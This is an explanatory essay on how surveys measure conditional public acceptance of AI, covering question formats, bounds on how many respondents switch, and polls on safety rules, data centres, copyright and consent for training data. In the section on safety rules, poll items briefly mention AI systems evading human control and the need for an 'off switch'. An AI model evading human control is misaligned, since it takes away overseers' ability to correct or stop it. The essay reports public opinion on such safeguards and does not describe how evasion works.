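# Conditional public acceptance of AI: what surveys find and what the conditions reveal

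## What conditional acceptance is and how surveys measure it

Conditional acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) means approving of an AI practice only if a stated condition is met. Suppose a photographer, Ana, has put several thousand of her pictures online, and a company wants to use them to train a program that generates new images. Ana would agree if the company asked her first and paid her, but she would object if it copied the pictures without doing so. A pollster who asked only whether she was for or against AI training would miss the conditions her answer depends on.

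*Between Trust and Risk* (Mallouhy, 2026), which is based on interviews and an online survey of 115 people, uses "conditional acceptance" more loosely, for people who use AI because it is practical but set prerequisites such as confidentiality and human oversight. In the stricter sense, a person accepts a practice with the condition and rejects it without. This definition lets researchers count such people, who are called switchers.

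Ana's answer could mean any of three things, which polls often merge. If she means "Yes, if you pay me," payment is enough for her to agree, but she might also agree without it. If she means "Only if you pay me," payment is necessary. She refuses without it, but she may also refuse with it, perhaps because the company also sells to armies. If she means "I'd be more willing if you paid me," payment might make her refusal less firm or her consent less grudging without changing her decision. Ana is a switcher only if payment is both enough and necessary for her to agree.

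Everyday language blurs the difference between "if" and "only if". *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, by Cariani and Rips, explains that a listener told that a student will pass if she hands in her paper may also conclude that she will fail if she does not. For *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, Liu and Barthel (2021) had 100 German speakers write sentences with *wenn* ("if") and *nur wenn* ("only if"). An assistant judged that the result would not occur without the condition in 67% of the *wenn* sentences and 98% of the *nur wenn* sentences. In their later experiments, the German for "on condition that" was the most likely of four expressions to mean that a condition was both sufficient and necessary. These findings suggest that two respondents can understand the same "if" question differently, though ordinary German sentences are only a rough guide to English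 polls.

### Kinds of condition

A condition is any feature of how AI is built or used that people's approval depends on. Most of the research concerns payment, transparency or control. Payment means money for the people whose work or data goes into a system. Transparency means telling people that a company is using their data, or that a machine wrote the text they are reading. Consent belongs with transparency but goes further, because it lets people refuse. Control means the power to steer, stop or undo what an AI system does. It may belong to a doctor, a regulator, or a user who can delete a chat history.

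Ana's conditions concern training, the stage at which a developer builds a model from data. Other conditions concern deployment, the use of the finished model. A reader may accept AI-written news if the newspaper labels it, and a patient may accept an AI diagnosis if a doctor checks it. One person can hold different views of the two stages. Ana might happily use an image generator at work but refuse to supply pictures for training it.

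Some researchers carefully separate the conditions they ask about. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) gave each participant 30 short scenarios about what might happen to their conversations with ChatGPT. The scenarios independently varied the purpose of using the conversations, from training future models to personalising advertising, and whether the user had consented in advance, had only been notified, or had been told nothing.

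### Question formats

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, warns that even small wording differences can change answers substantially. For conditional views, question format matters at least as much as wording, because it limits which meanings of "if" the answers can support.

The simplest format is a single statement that includes the condition: "AI companies should pay photographers before training on their pictures. Do you agree or disagree?" Ana agrees. So does a colleague who would have given her pictures away but doesn't object to being paid, and so does a photographer who wants no AI training at all but sees payment as the lesser evil. Only Ana is a switcher, but the survey counts all three as agreeing. The same problem arises when a question says the condition is absent. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether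 companies should be able to train on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent". Someone who answers no may accept training with consent, or may oppose it on any terms.

In a forced choice, the respondent picks between two statements, such as "Companies may train on public photographs freely" and "Companies must pay first". This prevents people from agreeing with everything, but it leaves no option for those in the middle or for a photographer who wants no training at all. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a British survey that shows how much can be missed without a middle option. The largest group, 43%, said that AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% saw more risks than benefits and 14% saw more benefits than risks. The last two figures alone would suggest two pessimists for every optimist.

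A third format is a series of proposals that adds one condition at a time. Ana might rate "A company may train on your pictures without telling you", then the same proposal if it tells her, then the same again if it tells her and pays her. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report a real series of this kind, on whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the user experience. Meta, which makes chatbots and so has a stake in the answers, ran the forum in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. The 393 US participants gave these answers before any discussion:

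| Chatbots should use past conversations... | Favour | In the middle | Oppose | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | 43.7% | 10.2% | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| if the user is informed | 67.2% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 67.3% | 10.1% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

Acceptance is more than 23 points higher when the user is told, but adding a right to delete makes almost no further difference. Because each condition is added to the earlier ones, the series cannot show how much a right to delete would matter to a user who had not been told. The wording also doesn't specify whether a chatbot consults old conversations while it answers or a company trains a new model on them.

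Conjoint experiments avoid the piling-up. In these surveys, people judge options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Ana might compare an offer of $5 a picture that requires her permission with an offer of $20 that does not. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries each compare nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly four times the difference that either of the other features made. A result like this supports the "more willing if" reading, but it does not show that safety is necessary for anyone, because respondents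 must choose one proposal even if they dislike both or would be content with either.

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, and then answers the survey again. If Ana's city held one, she would give her view on photographs on Friday, spend the weekend reading arguments about artists' incomes and the cost of licences and discussing them with strangers, and fill in the same questionnaire on Sunday night. In the Meta forum, which worked this way, participants met in small video groups to discuss proposals, with written arguments for and against, and questioned panels of experts with competing views. A control group of 1,108 people completed both surveys without deliberating, so the organisers could separate the effect of the discussions from changes that would have happened anyway.

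### Counting switchers from two percentages

Most polls publish totals, which don't show how each individual answered. Suppose that 35% of people would accept AI training on public photographs without payment, and 75% would accept it with payment. Then at least 40% would accept it only with payment.

People fall into four groups. Some accept training either way and some reject it either way. Some are switchers. The rest switch in reverse, accepting without payment and rejecting with it: an amateur who shares her pictures as a gift might take an offer of money as an insult. Write *p* for the share who accept without the condition, *q* for the share who accept with it, *s* for the switchers and *r* for the reverse switchers. People who accept either way count towards both *p* and *q*, so they drop out when one subtracts:

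*q* − *p* = *s* − *r*, and therefore *s* = *q* − *p* + *r*

Since *r* cannot be negative, the share of switchers is at least *q* − *p*, or at least 0 if *q* − *p* is negative. It cannot exceed *q*, because every switcher accepts with the condition, and it cannot exceed 1 − *p*, because every switcher rejects without it. With 35% and 75%, the floor is 40% and the ceiling is the smaller of 75% and 65%. Two very different populations produce the same poll:

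| Group | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either way | 35% | 10% |
| Switchers | 40% | 65% |
| Reverse switchers | 0% | 25% |
| Reject either way | 25% | 0% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these limits for the probability that a yes-or-no outcome would occur with a cause but not without it. If the cause is a condition and the outcome is acceptance, that probability is the share of switchers. Tian and Pearl also showed that no analysis can narrow the limits without further data or assumptions. If we assume that nobody switches in reverse, for example, the share is exactly *q* − *p*. Likewise in medicine, according to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), even a randomised trial cannot identify the probability that a treatment benefits a patient without strong, untestable assumptions. For payment,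 it seems reasonable to suppose that few people switch in reverse, so the share is probably near the 40% end.

Researchers can do better by asking the same people both questions and counting those whose answers change. The Meta forum did ask the same people, but its published tables give only totals for each proposal. In the US, 43.7% favoured the first proposal and 67.2% the second, so the share whose approval depended on being informed lies between 23.5% and 56.3%, before allowing for sampling error. This estimate depends heavily on how the analyst treats the undecided. Those limits count everyone who did not favour the first proposal as rejecting it, including the roughly one fifth of participants who were in the middle or did not know. If only open opponents count as rejecting it, the limits fall to 2.9% and 35.7%.

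It also depends on what "without the condition" means. In the first proposal in the series above, the user is explicitly not informed. The same forum also included a pair of proposals on using people's online activity to personalise a chatbot. Among US participants, 46.6% favoured the version that did not mention permission, and 67.7% favoured the one that added "with the permission of the user". Some of the 46.6% may have assumed that a company would ask for permission. Researchers can check for this by testing both a version that rules the condition out and one that does not mention it, as in an experiment for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Respondents imagined that they worked at a company and believed its AI model had come to have experiences of its own, then said whether they would support the project. One version of the scenario described safeguards, one said there were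 none, and one did not mention them.

### Why naming a condition can raise agreement

Part of the gap between *p* and *q* may come from acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" whatever the statement. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) measured this bias in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* by showing some people a claim and others its negation, then comparing the share who endorsed the claim with the share who rejected the negation. The two shares differed by 10 to 15 percentage points on a cheap online panel and by about 5 on a better one. Screening out inattentive respondents did not fully solve the problem. The statements were factual claims about politics, so the size of the bias may differ for approval of AI.

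The bias distorts results least when both questions have the same form, because it raises both *p* and *q* and much of it cancels out. It is a bigger problem when a pollster reports a single figure, since the result then depends on the wording. The bias favors the condition if the statement is "Companies should get consent before training", and the companies if it is "Companies should be able to train without consent". Cruz and colleagues recommend showing both statements and letting people choose, which supports using a forced choice even though it has no middle option.

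Social desirability, the wish to give an answer that reflects well on oneself, encourages respondents to support the condition, since few people like telling a pollster that artists should go unpaid. Naming a condition may also create a worry. A respondent who had never thought about consent may assume that the pollster mentioned it because companies were failing to ask for it.

Ana's neighbour, who has never published a picture, can demand that companies pay photographers without giving anything up. Her answer would be more informative if the question added that her own subscription would cost $3 more a month. Lundgren and Tallberg's results show how much such trade-offs matter. Respondents chose between proposals and also rated each one on a scale from 1 to 7. A safety aim raised ratings by only about 0.2 points, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. Lundgren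 and Tallberg take this as broad support for regulation whatever its design. That may be right, but a rating scale lets people approve of everything at once, and the preference for safety was much clearer when respondents had to pass over innovation to choose it.

All these formats record stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would do. Revealed preferences are what their actual choices suggest they want. The two can differ, and researchers use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between people's answers about an imagined choice and their behaviour when the consequences are real. Dreksler and colleagues caution that supporting a use of AI does not directly indicate an intention to use it. In their source database of 189 opinion studies, only 7% of the questions dealt with behaviour. Choices can also be a poor guide to what people want. If Ana clicks "accept" on a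 website's terms to reach her own albums, her click shows very little about her view of AI training. The difference matters to developers too, because they can base an alignment target (the values, rules or preferences they train an AI system to follow) on what people say, what they do, or both.

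## Polls on safety rules and human control

Many polls on AI regulation describe a rule and count how many people like it, which does not identify switchers. A few also vary what happens without the rule. One is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that polls the public about AI to inform policymakers, wrote the questions itself, recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, and weighted the answers to match the electorate. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

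### Rules, a ban or neither

Respondents compared three policies, two at a time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Under "No regulation", developers would have no new duties, and users would carry all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "Regulatory guardrails", developers would have to adopt safety and security standards, including measures to stop AI from helping people make bioweapons or from evading human control. Under "Ban", nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. In three more questions, respondents compared policies in the same way for data centres (buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems) in their own community.

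| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Data centres with AI safeguards, or with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Data centres with AI safeguards, or none locally | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |

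The institute interprets the 63% support for a ban as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. Without rules, 17% of voters chose more powerful AI over a ban, and with rules 66% did. So between 49% and 66% of voters would allow more powerful AI only with rules, which supports the institute's interpretation.

The remaining comparison, between rules and no rules, narrows the range. A reverse switcher would prefer no rules to a ban, and a ban to rules, so if her answers are consistent, she also prefers no rules to rules. Only 8% of voters chose no rules over rules, so reverse switchers add at most 8 points to the 49-point difference, and the range is 49% to 57%. This counts undecided voters as not accepting, and assumes that they are torn between the options. A stricter count includes only people who chose the ban over no rules and rules over the ban. Since 63% made the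 first choice and 66% made the second, at least 29% made both.

The ban in these questions is conditional, because it ends once research proves the systems safe. Someone who chose the ban may want the same protections as someone who chose standards, but want them in place before anyone builds the system. The institute says it presented regulation together with the counterargument, but the wording of these three questions includes no possible drawback of standards, such as slower innovation or more expensive AI.

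### Data centres with and without AI rules

Rules have a smaller effect on support for local data centres. Support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, although the wording of the ban stayed the same. Acceptance rose from 21% to 47%, so between 26% and 47% of voters would accept a local data centre only with the safeguards. Since just 6% preferred an unregulated data centre to a regulated one, the same consistency argument lowers the upper limit to 32%. The strict count, which includes only voters who switched from the ban to the regulated data centre, is much less certain. With 57% choosing the ban in the first question and 47% the regulated data centre in the second, as few as 4% of voters may have switched. In that case, nearly all of the rise in acceptance would have come from people who had been unsure.

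The press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, describes the result as majority support, but 47% is a plurality. Its nine-point lead over the ban only slightly exceeds the sampling error on that lead, about eight points. The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those voters could choose only a regulated data centre, an unregulated one or "not sure". When a ban was the alternative, Democrats split evenly, at 44% each, and Republicans favoured the data centre by 54% to 29%.

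A poll with a middle option had similar results. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI regulation, surveyed 2,202 registered voters from 17 to 19 July 2026. It found that 14% thought communities should support data centres for their economic and technological benefits, 42% saw benefits but wanted disclosure of energy use and stronger rules to protect residents, 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 15% were unsure. The 42% look like conditional supporters, but ARI did not ask what they would want if those rules were not adopted.

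Many people have no settled view, conditional or otherwise. When Caltech researchers asked about a national ban on data centres, 45% of respondents were not sure, 35% supported it and 20% opposed it. Opinion has also changed quickly. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, support for building data centres across the US fell from 65% of voters in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026.

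It is unclear why rules for AI systems should make people more willing to accept a data centre. The AI Policy Institute's safeguards "could include" safety requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. None of these deals with noise, water or electricity. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute offers one explanation in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). The institute has a stake in the subject, because it regards public support for data centres as vital to US dominance in AI. In a randomised experiment, it compared opinions of data centres with opinions of warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data centre.

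Other polls suggest that people object to the data centre itself more than to AI. A YouGov survey of 1,000 people in November 2025, described in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), found that concerns about a community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in accounting for support. In Change Research's April 2026 survey, 35% supported data centres when the question mentioned AI and 37% when it did not. If dislike of AI drove most of the opposition, one would expect a bigger gap, although many respondents probably thought of AI without a prompt. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, which found that opposition to local data centres had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm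 the country over the next decade had barely changed. Both explanations could be partly right. Dislike of the building may explain the recent rise, and worry about AI may explain why AI rules win some people over.

### Keeping people in control

The AI Policy Institute's highest figures come from statements about human control. It found that 86% agreed the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. It also found that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed.

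The word "until" covers two different attitudes. One voter might welcome such AI next year if a company gave a convincing demonstration. Another might agree with the statement because she expects no demonstration to ever convince her. The 82% figure includes both, but only the first is a switcher. The statement also does not specify who would judge the demonstration or what would count as control.

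Both questions ask whether people agree with a single statement, so acquiescence bias probably inflates the answers. Even if the bias were as large as the 10 to 15 points that Cruz and colleagues found on a cheap online panel, about two thirds of voters would still agree with the weaker of the two. The direction of opinion therefore seems reliable. It is harder to tell how strongly people hold these views, because an off switch sounds as if it has no downside.

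The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two UK research bodies, asked 3,513 UK residents a softer question, about what would make them more comfortable with AI. Greenberg, in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI*, reports that 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey in 2022/23. Procedures for appealing against an AI's decision would reassure 65%, and more information about how AI had contributed to a decision would reassure 61%. These answers fit the "more willing if" meaning of a condition, so the 72% is not an estimate of how many people would switch from rejecting AI to accepting it. Concern about all six uses of AI covered by both surveys also rose over the same period, so the ten-point increase may reflect more people needing reassurance rather than laws becoming more reassuring.

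In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked more precisely how much control people wanted. They surveyed two representative samples of Swiss adults, 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it. For each of seven situations in which an organisation might use AI to make a decision, respondents rated how acceptable AI would be and chose one of four levels of control: a human decides alone, a human decides with AI's help, AI decides but a human can intervene, or AI decides alone.

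Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%. Baumann and colleagues describe this as growing demand for human oversight. But human-only decisions involve no AI to oversee, so the eight-point rise shows more people rejecting AI rather than accepting it under supervision. The study also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, since much else happened in those 17 months.

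Anthropic (2026) reports a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov ran in November and December 2025. Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells AI systems and has proposed its own rules for advanced AI. The survey found that 71% of Americans wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Among the roughly 6% who used AI every day both at work and at home, the figure was 74%. These heavy users trusted AI companies more than other people did and were less inclined to slow development, but their views on what the government should do were nearly the same. Most of them want rules, but rules are evidently not a condition of their using AI, because they already use it every day without them.

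Support for government involvement is also lower when people are asked about specific areas. Anthropic asked about eight, and a majority of respondents wanted government to have more than a minimal role in only two, privacy and child safety.

Only 15% of Anthropic's respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. In a survey by the nonprofit Fathom, reported in its *AI Governance*, the figures were 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 71% for independent experts. Fathom asked whom people trust to put guardrails in place, which may seem to involve less power than deciding AI's future. The figures for companies differ by 46 points, so neither should be quoted alone, but experts came first in both surveys. Distrust of companies may be one reason people insist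 on outside control.

### Conditions with a stated cost

Few of these questions told respondents about a condition's drawbacks, but the AI Policy Institute included objections in some of its other questions. After reading that critics feared slower AI development and too much government influence over private companies, 59% still supported government safety testing and 23% opposed it. A bill to require safety tests before release had 71% support and 13% opposition after a similar warning. Shared international standards had the least support, with 55% in favor and 26% opposed after a warning about foreign influence over US companies and unrestricted competition from China. Support for all three proposals was below the 78% who chose standards over no regulation, but the proposals also differed, so the objections may not explain the whole difference.

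Longer arguments do not seem to overturn support for regulation either. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a survey of 1,202 US adults in July and August 2025. Respondents read briefings and arguments on both sides, which experts from each side had reviewed. According to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals they considered.

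Fathom, an organisation that wants to develop new ways of governing AI, built its survey around such trade-offs. It says philanthropists fund it and it accepts no corporate donations. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that Fathom surveyed 2,036 people from 29 January to 4 February 2026. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then rated them again with downsides attached, and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

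Child safety was the most popular principle, and 90% called it very important. Mentioning a principle's drawback made little difference to its rating. Holding companies accountable was still important to 87% even if it created liability risks, and verification was still important to 86% even if it slowed innovation. But Fathom reports that the public was split when it had to choose between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster deployment with continued monitoring. Speed mattered much more when respondents could choose it than when the question mentioned slower innovation only as a drawback.

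Support also weakened when people were asked to give up some national control. Fathom found that 83% wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, until people understood its risks better. But only 47% supported international cooperation, and this fell to 34% when cooperation would require the US to give up some control. So between 13% and 47% of respondents supported cooperation only if the US kept control. Here people's wish to control AI competes with their wish for their own country to be in control.

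Answers also depend on how pollsters describe the alternative. When Fathom asked people to choose, 49% preferred international coordination on AGI and 41% preferred that the US keep full control of its own course. Republicans were the only group to favour national control. Yet Gallup found that only 19% of Republicans wanted the US to work on AI independently, while more preferred working with a small or large group of allies. Working with allies sounds friendlier than giving up control, though any binding agreement with them would also limit what the US could do.

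Voters sometimes put local concerns ahead of national advantage. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a US policy organisation, 48% of voters wanted the country to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if companies then built more data centres overseas. Only 28% wanted to make it easier to build at home. Respondents seem most willing to accept losses to companies or to progress in general, which few of them would notice directly. They are divided over losing national control.

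### Electricity bills and payments to residents

Data-centre polls are among the few AI polls that put a cost or benefit into dollars. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a survey of 2,093 US adults that the polling company Public First ran for the news outlet POLITICO from 16 to 19 January 2026. Before cost was mentioned, 37% supported a new data centre within three miles of their home, 28% opposed it and 36% did neither. A $10 rise in monthly energy bills halved support for a local data centre. With a $25 rise, 48% of the people who had originally said they could support one were opposed. Because the pollsters asked the same people about each price, this figure directly measures the share of potential supporters who would oppose the project unless the increase was below $25.

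Polls from autumn 2026 confirm that people object to paying for data centres. *New Consumer Reports Study Shows Americans Don't Want To Pay* (Corbett, 2026) reports that half of respondents called it "unacceptable" to pass the costs on to residents. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters said they would be more supportive if developers offset those costs. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that promises to pay for electricity and reduce local environmental damage weakened support for statewide moratoriums. Because these conditions would cost residents nothing, the responses show that people would rather not pay, but reveal less about how much they value the conditions.

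Some pollsters have asked residents whether they would accept a data centre in exchange for a benefit. In a poll by the data scientist David Shor, which the Revolving Door Project criticises, 31% supported new AI data centres in their community and 44% opposed them. If the data centres brought a 10% cut in property taxes, 59% supported them and 18% opposed them. At least 28% of voters would therefore accept a data centre only with the tax cut. The Revolving Door Project objects that Shor seems to have made up the 10% figure. Shor pointed to Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centres bring in a large amount of tax revenue. If few communities could expect such a cut, the poll measures support for an offer most people will never receive.

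Surveys can also measure what economists call willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would permit something. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 US adults for *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), and 2,642 of them did not support a local data centre. It asked these non-supporters to imagine a company negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all residents, and to say how large the rebate would have to be to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Richer people asked for more, with a median of $10,000 for households with incomes below $75,000 and $50,000 for those above $150,000. If these answers are taken at face value, a $10,000 rebate would persuade half of the non-supporters and raise local support from under 20% to almost 60%.

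A poll four months later suggests that money would achieve much less. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,500 registered voters in early to mid-October 2026. Heatmap, an energy news company, asked whether they would accept a one-time cash payment in exchange for a data center near them. A majority said that no amount would be enough. Among the rest, the median price was again about $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because some people entered $999,999, the maximum allowed.

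Opposition may have hardened between June and October, and a cash payment may feel different from a tax rebate, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. The National Security Institute asked "under what conditions" people would support the project, which suggests that some condition exists, whereas Heatmap explicitly offered the answer that no sum would be enough. However, people lose nothing by refusing or naming an inflated price in a survey, so some of Heatmap's refusers might take a real offer.

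At least one developer has made such an offer. NorthPoint, which is developing a data centre project linked to Amazon, proposed paying residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each, about the median price in both surveys. According to Heatmap, residents compared the offer to a bribe.

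## Polls on consent and payment for training data

Unlike the residents of Hazle Township, most writers and artists received no offer, because AI developers copied their work before the argument about permission and payment began. This makes polls on the subject harder to interpret. A respondent who says that AI companies should pay may be naming a condition for accepting training, or she may want compensation for something she would have refused.

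### Two British polls

The publisher Cambridge University Press & Assessment commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,221 British adults. According to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*, views were similar in every age group and region. Freshwater Strategy (2026) polled British voters for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies. CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) presents the results as support for changing the law so that companies can train AI in the UK. Each sponsor got an answer that suited it, because publishers would earn money from licences that technology companies would have to buy.

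| | YouGov for Cambridge | Freshwater for CCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, as the sponsor words it | "making companies pay for what they have used from content creators" | "allowing AI models to learn from publicly available online content" |
| Result | 67% in favour, 9% against | Supporters ahead by 14 points |
| Condition mentioned | Payment | None |

The two results are compatible because a voter can think both that AI models should be allowed to learn from websites and that companies should pay the people who wrote them. CCIA's release gives only the 14-point lead, which could mean 45% against 31%, or 57% against 43% if nobody was undecided. If support was 45%, and only 9% of the public opposed payment, as in the other poll, then at least 36% would let models learn from online content and either want companies to pay for it or have no firm view on payment.

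The wording probably helped both sponsors. Cambridge's phrase refers to content that companies "have used", so a respondent who wants to end all training could still agree that companies owe money for what they have already taken. The 67% is therefore not the share who would accept training with payment, and subtracting Freshwater's figure from it does not show how many people would change their minds if companies paid. In the Freshwater poll, "learn" suggests a person studying, and "publicly available" may sound like "free to use", although copyright covers most of what people publish online. Neither phrase mentions permission.

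Freshwater also found much more support among people who use AI than among people who do not, with supporters leading by 37 points among users. If these are the 68% of voters who reported using AI assistants, opponents must have led by about 35 points among everyone else. CCIA expects the political case for AI-friendly rules to strengthen as more people use AI. That would follow if using AI changes people's minds about training, but people who already approved of training may have started using AI sooner.

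### Polls in the United States and Australia

An American poll suggests that the mention of copyright matters too. In *Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed* (2024), YouGov asked more than 12,800 US adults whether companies should be allowed to use "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data" to train AI. 20% said they should and 44% said they should not. Opponents led by 24 points, while British voters supported much the same practice by 14. The polls were in different countries and almost two years apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference. American opinion does not seem to divide by party, since 43% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were opposed.

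The question did not say whether the companies had permission. In the same survey, YouGov found that 28% thought AI companies rarely or never had permission to use copyrighted content, while 22% thought they usually or always did. Some of the 20% who approved may therefore have assumed that the copyright holders had agreed. Without a second version of the question that specifies whether the companies had permission, the poll cannot show how many people's approval depends on consent.

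In Australia, Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026), a July report for the website SafeAI.org.au, combines several surveys with focus groups. In a January survey of 2,010 adults, 72% were concerned about copyright issues from AI training and 74% about AI content replacing the work of musicians and artists. Concern was high about all 17 risks that the pollsters named, with at least 66% concerned about each, and copyright ranked fourteenth.

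The report's summary says that a majority supports a fair deal for creators, but the evidence for this comes from the focus groups. In six online groups held in May 2026, most of the 34 participants wanted AI companies to buy licences. The most popular proposal was based on how radio stations pay for music, with a capped fee going to artists, and all six groups thought it a fair compromise. In further groups in June, participants worried about how to enforce payment against foreign companies, and one wondered whether each creator would get "like, one cent". They wanted the companies to pay rather than taxpayers or users, though some accepted that subscribers might bear part of the cost. Groups this small can show people's reasons, but not how many Australians would accept training if creators were paid.

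### The UK copyright consultation

One widely quoted figure on British opinion comes from a government consultation, not a poll. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the UK government consulted on whether to change copyright law for AI training. It preferred a new exception that would let developers train on copyrighted works unless the copyright holder opted out. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 3% of those who responded through the consultation's online survey chose this plan. In the same survey, 88% chose to require a licence in every case, 7% chose no change to the law, and 0.5% chose an exception with no opt-out. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* presented the 3% as the share of the public who agreed with the government.

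The 3% is about 300 of the 10,112 people and organisations who responded online. Pollsters try to choose a sample that resembles the population, but anyone can answer a consultation, and those who do usually have something at stake or belong to a group that urged them to take part. More than 3,000 responses used or adapted templates from interested organisations. The government acknowledges that the result partly reflects the large response from creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured an exception, with or without an opt-out, but there were far fewer of them.

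Each online respondent could also choose only one option. Someone who preferred compulsory licences but would have tolerated an opt-out is included in the 88%, so even among respondents, the 3% does not measure how many would have accepted the government's plan.

The consultation is better evidence of organised groups' objections. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), many in the creative industries thought an opt-out would be impractical, while some in the AI and research sectors thought it would be stricter than the rules in other countries. Respondents agreed more about transparency. The law firm Wiggin notes that over 90% wanted developers to disclose the content they use for training, although technology companies preferred disclosure to be voluntary. In March 2026, the government announced that the opt-out plan was no longer its preferred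 option, citing the strong views in the consultation and gaps in the evidence.

The wider public's views seem to have changed very little during this dispute. YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024) surveyed 5,406 British adults in October 2024, two months before the consultation opened. When YouGov put the same question to 9,816 adults in March 2026, the share choosing each answer had changed by at most four percentage points.

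### Personal data

Many people who will never license a novel or a photograph to an AI company have years of posts on Facebook or Instagram. In 2025, Meta, which owns both, began training AI on Europeans' personal data without asking for their consent. The privacy group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training.

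noyb had a legal reason to ask. Meta relies on "legitimate interest", a ground in European data protection law that can allow a company to use data without consent, and courts consider what users would reasonably expect when they judge such a claim. As noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) explains, the group had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action.

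Its question was whether people wanted their data used for training, so the other 93% may include people who did not mind as well as people who firmly opposed it. The 7% figure also does not show how many of the others would have agreed if Meta had asked them first or offered them something in return. In Meta's 2023 forum, 67% of US participants favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if the user was informed. The gap between 7% and 67% may partly reflect differences in country, type of data and purpose, and partly the difference between wanting something and favouring it under a condition.

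The noyb survey also shows that a condition such as "if the user is informed" may guarantee little. Almost three quarters of the German users had heard of Meta's plans, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% recalled Meta informing them. Not opting out is weak evidence of consent from users who don't remember being informed.

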